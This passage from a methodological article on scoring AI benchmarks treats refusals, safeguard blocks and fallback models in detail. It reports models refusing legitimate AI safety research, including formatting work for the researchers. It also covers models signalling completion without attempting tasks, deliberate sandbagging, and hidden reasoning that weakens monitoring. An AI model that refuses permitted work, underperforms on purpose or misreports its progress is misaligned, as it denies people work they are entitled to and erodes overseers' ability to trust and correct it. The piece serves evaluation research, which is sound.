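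A tester who ran AI-development tasks on Fable 5 on 9 or 10 June could have repeated them after the change. If the API then blocked a task, the first score on that task would be suspect. This assumes the new classifier covered the same requests as the hidden safeguard, which seems likely because Anthropic gives the same examples for both.

### Comparisons that help

Without a visible trace, an evaluator has to infer unwillingness from how the model behaves under different conditions.

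| Comparison | Result that points to refusal | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The same task in neutral wording | The score rises | The new wording is clearer or contains a hint |
| A harmless task of equal difficulty | The model does well on it but badly on the sensitive one | The match is poor, or the model knows less about the sensitive subject |
| Another access tier | The score rises with fewer safeguards | The provider also changed the model or its filters between runs |
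| Measures of effort, such as tool calls and tokens | Failed attempts at sensitive tasks are much shorter than failed attempts at neutral ones | The model saw that it was stuck, or misjudged its budget |
| Visible reasoning | The model writes that it would rather not help, then fails | It considered refusing, tried anyway and wasn't good enough |

A truly hazardous task is hard to word neutrally, since a request to write an exploit remains one however the tester phrases it. *Propensities Please* (2026) instead tested models on a harmless task in two forms, one plain and one with a note presenting it as a dangerous-capability evaluation. Missing knowledge can't explain a lower score with the note, because the task is the same. The note might still distract the model, which a tester could check by adding an unrelated note of the same length. The models had instructions to underperform on dangerous-capability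 evaluations, so the results can't show how often models do so unprompted.

Matching a sensitive task with a harmless one requires evidence that the two call for the same skills. For studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are, then checking that results on the harmless task predict results on similar tasks. Its example of an acceptable prediction has an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning it explains more than a quarter of the variation in the results. That is a low threshold for detecting refusals, because if most of the variation remains unexplained, a ten-point gap between two sets of tasks could easily come from a poor match.

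Changing the access tier mainly tests whether the provider is blocking requests, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench. If the score stays low with the filters off, the model itself may still be refusing. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the UK institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and that the model still refused in 64% of the runs in one experiment.

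Filters can also make a model look more restrained than it is. In the tests for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI turned off the cyber classifiers to find out what the model would attempt by itself. With the classifiers on, a tester might have mistaken a blocked attack for the model's decision not to attack.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester gives two models the same 100 sensitive tasks and 100 neutral tasks of matched difficulty. One of the models, used for comparison, is known not to refuse. The numbers are invented.

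| Model | Neutral tasks solved | Sensitive tasks solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on test | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Comparison model | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

The comparison model's 5-point gap suggests that the sensitive tasks are slightly harder. Subtracting it from the 30-point gap leaves an excess gap of 25 points, which is the estimate of how much unwillingness lowered the score.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the tested model, if fully willing, would also have lost only five points and scored 65%. This could be false if its developer had filtered hacking or virology out of the training data, because missing knowledge could then explain the whole 25-point loss. It would also be false if the comparison model had seen some of the sensitive tasks in training.

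If refusals were equally likely on easy and hard tasks, the model must have held back on about 38% of the sensitive ones (25/65). If a scanner found explicit refusals in only 10% of attempts, those would account for 6.5 of the 25 points, and the other 18.5 could come from hidden refusals or from a false assumption. The tester should then look at effort and reasoning in the failed attempts that the scanner didn't flag.

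The sample is also small. With one attempt per task and independent results, the 95% interval for the excess gap is about 7 to 43 points. With 400 tasks of each kind, it would be about 16 to 34 points.

A suitable comparison model may be hard to find. David and Gervais's modified Gemma models were also better than the official versions at ordinary coding, so their neutral scores would not have matched. When neutral scores differ, the predicted score on sensitive tasks depends on how the difference is adjusted for. Suppose the comparison model scores 70% on neutral tasks and 35% on sensitive ones, while the tested model scores 35% on neutral tasks. Subtracting 35 points predicts that the tested model will score zero on sensitive tasks, while halving its neutral score predicts 17.5%. Even a helpful-only model is an imperfect comparison, as Mythos 5's half-hearted DNA designs showed.

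### Refusal and sabotage in safety research

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had to separate refusals from hidden bad work by AI research assistants. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 Preview, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as an assistant inside a simulated AI company, where another AI model played the user and made up the tool outputs. The tasks included research on making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing to outsiders.

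The researchers counted refusals separately from sabotage, meaning deliberately doing the work badly. They gave a language-model grader a description of good and poor work in each scenario, and it flagged a small share of the runs as possible sabotage. The researchers read a subset of the flagged runs and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the model had given reasonable grounds for a choice that wasn't the best. They found no confirmed sabotage by any model, but Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused. If the study had only recorded whether the work got done, these refusals could have been mistaken for sabotage or a lack of skill.

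The study also included a matched comparison that kept the same research activities, such as generating training data, but gave them ordinary aims, such as better mathematics or fewer errors in using tools. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 refused these versions far less often, which suggests that the purpose of the research drove the refusals. Whether the research would change the assistant itself or some other model made no overall difference.

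The model playing the user, which had instructions to look for misbehaviour, sometimes made the ordinary tasks sound worrying. In one case, it turned a task about improving mathematics into one about training models to solve students' homework instead of teaching the students. After the researchers removed those instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less, but Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly more. A tester who has a model write the neutral versions of tasks should read them before relying on the comparison.

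Some refusals would have been easy to miss. When the models worked without a user, they could call a tool to signal that they had finished. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often called it without having attempted the task, so anyone checking only the submission log would have thought the work was complete. If a model stopped working without calling the tool, it got a reminder to continue. After two or three reminders, the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and started on it. This is good evidence that they had been unwilling rather than unable, since a reminder would not have given them an ability they lacked.

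The study's method of simulating conversations makes refusals harder to count. If an assistant refused, the model playing the user could go back to an earlier point and try a different approach, so one run could contain both a refusal and a completed task. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between what happened in the last version of the conversation, in any version, and on average across versions. Counting only the last version would miss refusals that the simulated user overcame.

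Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers with some of their real work. In one case, they asked it to format text describing the study's scenarios, and it declined because the research involved deception. The model could format text, so a lack of ability can't explain this refusal.

The absence of confirmed sabotage is weaker evidence. A model might sabotage research only when confident nobody will notice, and the researchers could not read GPT-5's reasoning. The refusal results are also dated. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 refused safety-research requests less often than any earlier model it had tested, and that Fable 5 refused only slightly more often than Mythos 5. However, those tests used single requests for help with code, and the institute's simulations were much longer.

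### Sandbagging

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This lowers its capability score just as a refusal does, but the model appears to cooperate. *Propensities Please* points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because a tester has to compare the score with the model's real ability, which may be unknown.

Researchers have mostly studied sandbagging in models that they trained or told to do it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared ten test models and another tried to work out which were sandbagging. With only ten models and one detecting team, the study could not estimate a detection rate. The researchers used several promising methods, including probes of the models' internal activity, only after they knew which models were sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional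 networks* (2026) reviews later work and reports that such probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception. A probe that works on a model trained to sandbag may therefore miss sandbagging in a commercial model that does it differently.

Another approach looks for scores well below what guessing would produce. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 12 or fewer right this way is about one in 1,000, so such a low score suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. Psychologists use this principle to detect patients who fake memory problems. But when *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied it to small language models that had been told to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals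 a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F 58% of the time.

An odd preference for certain answer positions could be a warning sign, but a model that is merely guessing may also favour some positions, so the tester would need to know how the model normally spreads its answers. Neither method helps much with capture-the-flag tasks, where a guess almost never succeeds and a model can score zero even when it is trying.

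The most detailed evidence for a commercial model comes from Anthropic's check of Mythos 5. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, rate 2,440 transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. The transcripts came from tests of AI research, biology and cybersecurity, and the 1,700 biology transcripts were from a helpful-only version. Nine of the 2,440 scored high enough for a researcher to read them.

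Two of the nine were the half-hearted DNA designs. In six others, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a proper attempt. In the last one, the model rejected a trick that would have unfairly improved its score. The six transcripts show why a tester shouldn't count every mention of refusing as a refusal. Anthropic concluded that the final Mythos 5 showed no concerning sandbagging, but the company calls the check lightweight, and reading only the flagged transcripts cannot show how many cases the grader missed.

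### Reasoning that models do not write down

Anthropic's check depended largely on what the model had written, and written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

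In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test could only solve problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

Deciding to hold back on a task probably takes much less thought than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. A model like Astra could therefore decide to hold back without writing anything about it, though the test doesn't show that it does. A written statement that the model would rather not help is still useful evidence of refusal, but the lack of one in its reasoning is weaker evidence that the model isn't holding back than it was a year ago.

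The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. Long attempts may therefore remain more informative than short ones, but a model that gives up at the start without saying so leaves very little reasoning to read. The models in this test were following explicit instructions, and the institute has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

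## Scoring affected attempts and reporting the result

After finding the affected attempts, an evaluator has to decide how to score them. The same log can produce a score near zero or near 100% depending on the scoring rule, so the evaluator should choose the rule that fits the claim they want to make.

| Rule | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Count a refusal as a failure | How often the deployed system completes the tasks without a substitute |
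| Drop the affected attempts | How often the model succeeds on the attempts that got through |
| Rerun the tasks under other access | What the model can do with fewer safeguards |
| Accept the fallback's answer | How often a customer with fallback gets a working result |
| Report bounds | The range of ability consistent with the run |

Inspect's default settings usually give refusals a score of zero, so an evaluator can easily count them as failures by accident. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect supports fallback only through Anthropic's own API. On Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure, and in batch jobs, it ignores the setting and gives a warning. An evaluator who misses the warning could easily publish a score as "with fallback" when every refusal had counted as a failure. Fallback is also unavailable for Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models that Anthropic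 now lists as having classifiers, because it has no permitted substitute.

### The Cybench counts under each rule

Kassianik and colleagues published enough counts from their July Cybench runs to compare most of the rules. Suppose a model makes N attempts, solves S of them and refuses R.

- With refusals as failures, the score is S / N.
- With refusals dropped, it is S / (N − R).
- The lower bound is S / N, which assumes that the model would have failed every refused attempt. The upper bound is (S + R) / N, which assumes that it would have solved them all.

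The distance between the bounds is R / N, the refusal rate.

| Model | Solved / failed / refused | Refusals as failures | Refusals dropped | Bounds | Later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 / 14 / 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 79.5–88.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 / 1 / 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 65.8–99.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 / 0 / 106 | 9.4% | 100% | 9.4–100% | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 / 0 / 117 | 0% | No value | 0–100% | None |

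The bounds on Fable's score are 0% and 100%, so its run provides no information about its hacking ability. Dropping the refusals leaves no attempts to score.

Dropping refusals would raise Sol's score to 100% and move it from second-last to joint first with GPT-5.5 in the earlier comparison of seven models. But that score is based on only 11 attempts. A model that solved 87.2% of attempts, as Sol did in the later run, would solve all 11 about 22% of the time. The perfect record is therefore weak evidence of Sol's skill and of the filter letting through the easier tasks.

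Terra's counts are better evidence that the refused tasks were harder. A model that solves 85.5% of attempts, as Terra did in the later run, would almost never solve 77 out of 78 by chance. If Terra was equally skilled in both runs, the later score implies that it could have solved about 23 of the 39 attempts it refused, or 59%, compared with 99% of the attempts it didn't refuse. The comparison is imperfect because the defensive scores also fell between the runs and some of Terra's 17 later failures may have been refusals. Still, dropping refusals probably made Terra look better than it was.

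Luna's later score can fall below its lower bound because the bounds account only for refusals and treat the model, the service and the results of the other attempts as fixed. If the 117 attempts were independent, chance would add a margin of about seven percentage points either side of 79.5%. The real margin is probably wider, because the three attempts at each challenge tend to succeed or fail together.

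Hidden refusals would also widen the range. If seven of Luna's 14 ordinary failures were actually hidden refusals, its upper bound would rise from 88% to 94%.

Bounds can still settle some comparisons. GPT-5.5's range, 94% to 100%, is entirely above Luna's, so the recorded refusals can't explain its lead over Luna. But Terra's range includes DeepSeek v4 Flash's score of 86.4%, so we can't tell from the July counts which of those two is better at hacking.

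A rerun under different access usually gives the best single estimate of ability. The evaluator should repeat every task, not only the refused ones. If Kassianik and colleagues had rerun only Luna's ten refused attempts, they could not have seen that its overall score had fallen.

A model can score lower without its safeguards than with them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that this happened with OpenAI's older model o1 on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that training a model to be helpful-only can weaken it. If a rerun scores below the original lower bound, the evaluator should consider this possibility as well as chance.

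Technical failures need a separate label. Six of MiniMax M3's Cybench attempts ended in timeouts or other API errors. Kassianik and colleagues counted these attempts as failures because their evaluation covered the model together with its provider. Excluding them would raise MiniMax's score of 76.5% by about four percentage points. The change is small, but an evaluator who excludes refusals and counts API errors, or the reverse, should explain why.

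### When the refused tasks differ from the rest

Dropping refusals from the score amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on the refused attempts as on the others. This is unlikely because safeguards target certain subjects, and a model's skill varies by subject.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 secure-coding tasks, of which a model can solve 90%, and 40 exploit-writing tasks, of which it can solve 30%. Without safeguards, it would solve 54 + 12 = 66 tasks. If safeguards block 30 of the exploit-writing tasks at random, the model solves 54 secure-coding tasks and three of the ten remaining exploit-writing tasks.

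| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Refusals as failures | 57 / 100 = 57% |
| Refusals dropped | 57 / 70 = 81% |
| Bounds | 57–87% |
| True ability | 66% |

The dropped score is too high because the 70 remaining tasks are mostly coding. The evaluator can correct for this by scoring each subject separately and giving each its original weight: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. The correction works only if refusals are random within each subject, and it can be imprecise. With three successes in ten exploit attempts, the true rate for that subject could plausibly be between 7% and 65%, which puts the overall score between about 57% and 80%.

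Late refusals introduce another bias, because long attempts are more likely to be blocked and hard tasks often need more steps. The attempts that finish will therefore be on easier tasks, on average, than the full set, even within one subject. In its tests of Fable 5.1, LatchBio found many refusals partway through an analysis, with a median of about 1,900 tokens written before the block. It recommends a fallback so that customers don't lose this work. An evaluator measuring Fable alone can't count the fallback's contribution, but dropping these runs would remove many of the longer ones.

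An evaluator who drops affected attempts should drop them whether they succeeded or failed. Counting refusals only in failed attempts, as Kassianik and colleagues did on Cybench, probably matters little when the harness stops at the first refusal. But if the harness retries after a refusal, the same rule would discard the affected attempts that failed and keep those that succeeded, so the score would be too high.

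To compare models on the same tasks, an evaluator can use only the tasks that none of them refused, but one model that refuses many tasks can then eliminate most of the benchmark. Including Fable 5 in the July Cybench comparison would have left no tasks.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, compared models in roughly this way. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a fallback, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the composite set, which included tasks that Opus had taken over, Fable's pass rate was 22.0% and GPT-5.5's was 24.0%.

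If GPT-5.5's two scores cover the same two sets of tasks as Fable's, the tasks that Fable completed alone were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the full set, so dropping the others would have changed the difficulty very little. The published figures aren't fully consistent, though. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. Combining these gives 0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%, a point below the published composite, so the figures may use different sets of tasks or different weights.

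### Scores from repeated attempts

The effect of refusals on pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, depends on whether the refusals are spread across tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose a model that never refuses has a 30% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Its chance of failing a task ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so its pass@10 is about 97%.

If the provider blocks a random 30% of attempts, the chance of success on each attempt falls from 30% to 0.7 × 30% = 21%, and pass@10 is 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or 91%. If the provider instead always blocks the same 30% of tasks, the model can't solve those. It still solves 97% of the rest within ten attempts, so pass@10 is 0.7 × 97% = 68%.

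| Pattern of refusals | Pass rate | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 97% |
| A random 30% of attempts | 21% | 91% |
| Every attempt at 30% of tasks | 21% | 68% |

The last two patterns have the same refusal rate and the same pass rate, so the evaluator cannot distinguish them by these rates. If the blocks are random, the model gets about seven real tries per task instead of ten. The evaluator can fix this by continuing until every task has ten unblocked attempts, which would take about 14 attempts per task on average. More attempts would not help with tasks that the provider always blocks.

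Even with only three attempts per challenge, Terra's pass rate of 65.8% on Cybench is compatible with a pass@3 anywhere from 67% to 100%, depending on how its 39 refusals were spread across the 39 challenges. If there was one refusal on each challenge, each had two unrefused attempts. Only one of those 78 attempts failed, so Terra would have solved every challenge at least once. If the refusals were instead all three attempts at 13 challenges, Terra would have solved only the other 26. Evaluators who publish pass@k should therefore give the number of refusals for each task.

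### Scores that include a substitute's answers

A fallback score measures two models working together. It is the right score for customers who use both, but it can poorly reflect how either model performs alone.

Two sets of scores from Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, show how far the results can differ. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), fallback to Opus 4.8 mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both kinds of score for the next model, run with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as substitutes. The table's figures for Fable 5 are from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

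| Model and test | Fallback accepted | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, overall index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Changing the rule lowered Fable 5's overall index by only 0.22 points, because the index combines many kinds of work and the safeguards rarely affected most of them. On GPQA Diamond, the same change lowered Fable's score by 37.6 points and moved it from second place to 94th. The choice of rule therefore matters to chemists, though customers who use Fable for legal work can safely ignore it.

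The drop on GPQA is weak evidence about Fable's knowledge of science. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered 37.6% of all the questions. If it was right about 93% of the time when it took over, Fable refused about 40% of the questions and was right on about 93% of the rest. Refusals would then account for the entire drop to 55.56%.

The results on SRE Bench, a test of site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), are harder to interpret. Vals AI reports that a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two scores imply 60 successes, 28 of them without help. Fable therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%, while the success rate with help was 32 of 195, or 16%. The same run scores 10.7% if tasks with help count as failures, 22.9% if successes with help count, and 42% if tasks with help are excluded. Fable's own success rate on all 262 tasks could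 be anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%, depending on how many of the 195 it would have solved alone.

We can't tell from these counts why the helped tasks went so much worse. The substitutes may be weaker at this work, the tasks may be harder, or a model that takes over halfway may have trouble continuing another model's work. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would help test whether difficulty is the reason. If it solved the helped tasks and the others at about the same rate, difficulty would be an unlikely explanation.

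Counting a task as a failure because a fallback occurred can also be too harsh, since Fable may have done most of the work before the switch. Inspect's count of fallbacks for an attempt includes any that occurred while a model was grading the answer, so an evaluator who relies on that count could discard an attempt that the tested model completed alone.

The date of a score matters too, because Vals AI has probably changed the tests in its index. Fable 5's index was about 75% at its launch in June, but Vals AI's page for the model now shows 66.54%. Its launch score is therefore not comparable with Fable 5.1's, which was about 68% in September.

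A change in safeguards can look like a change in the model. The benchmark BridgeBench gave a score of zero to tasks that Fable 5 rerouted, and the model's results appeared to collapse. A customer with fallback would have received answers to those tasks, so the zeros would be a poor estimate of that customer's results.

The data company Mercor also tested Fable 5 again after its return in July. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on debugging tasks that use records from running software, but barely changed on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work (from 43.6% to 43.3%). Mercor suggests that the returned model struggles with diagnosis, but refusals could produce the same result. If refusals count as failures, blocking 28% of the debugging tasks that the model would otherwise have solved would explain the whole drop. If a substitute model solved half of the blocked tasks, the classifier would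 have had to block about 56% of the tasks that Fable 5 would otherwise have solved. A breakdown of refused, rerouted and ordinary failed attempts would show which explanation is right.

### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, addresses refusals directly. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in the documents that companies publish with their models. Each criterion is worth one point, or half a point if the report meets only the minimum.

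One criterion covers safeguards. To meet the minimum, a report must name the safeguards active in each evaluation and state whether the testers tried to get round them. For full credit, it must also describe how hard they tried, or explain why they didn't try. Under the same criterion, a report should disclose, where applicable, how far refusals affected the results, for instance by giving the number of items with refusals.

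STREAM's wording leaves room for vague reporting. Its own example of good text says that testers "observed a high refusal rate" and spent another 12 hours on ways around it, but it omits the number of refused items, so a reader can't calculate bounds.

Several other STREAM criteria apply indirectly. To get full credit, a report that uses only part of a benchmark must give the original number of items and explain how the subset was chosen, and dropping refused tasks creates such a subset. The criteria also cover scoring details that readers would not expect, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under different conditions, such as different levels of safeguards. STREAM is a reporting standard, so evaluators choose their own scoring rule. It was written for biology and chemistry, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be fairly simple to extend to cybersecurity.

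NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks on language models and agents, and for analysing and reporting the results. The announcement does not mention refusals, but a rule for them would belong in the part on analysis and reporting.

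The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), international guidance from July, covers less of the problem. It excludes refusal testing and other tests of safeguards. It also excludes agent evaluations and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for those. "Refusal testing" here means tests designed to find out whether a model refuses, so the exclusion gives no guidance on how to handle an unwanted refusal in a test of ability.

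Some general advice from governments is still useful. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* tells evaluators to record their scoring methods and look for errors in the detailed results. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises them to state the purpose of an evaluation and the uses it should inform. For refusals, stating the purpose is the most important of these steps, because the purpose determines which of the five rules is appropriate.

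### A checklist for writers and readers

A good report can cover the essentials in a few lines. The report on Terra's first run could read, "We ran the model three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges in July 2026, through OpenAI's API, before account verification. Of the 117 attempts, the model solved 77, failed one and refused 39. The success rate was 65.8%, counting refusals as failures. The model's ability could be anywhere from 65.8% to 99.1%, before accounting for sampling error." Readers could calculate the other scores from these counts.

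The table lists what a writer should include, what STREAM asks for on the same point, and what a reader can reasonably do if the information is missing.

| What to report | What STREAM asks for | What a reader can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim: ability, performance for users, or strength of safeguards | The capability and the threat that the test addresses | Treat the score as describing only the system tested, on that date |
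| Model version, provider, access tier, fallback setting and dates | The model version and active safeguards | Avoid ranking models whose safeguards may have differed |
| Separate counts of solved, failed, refused, blocked, rerouted and technically failed attempts | The number of items with refusals, as an example of how to report their effect | Look for unusually low costs or few tool calls, and don't read a low score as a lack of ability |
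| The scoring rule, with the score under at least one other rule | Scoring details that readers would not expect | Consider that refusals may have counted as failures |
| Which tasks the affected attempts came from | The size and selection of any subset | Distrust pass@k and any score that leaves out refused tasks |
| How the evaluator detected refusals, and the detector's error rates | No specific request for refusals, though it asks whether testers checked automated graders | Treat a reported refusal rate of zero with caution |
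| Results of any rerun, in a separate row with its own date | Results under alternative conditions | Avoid crediting the whole change to safeguards |
| Sampling uncertainty, in addition to the bounds | An uncertainty measure and the number of runs | Ignore small differences between models |
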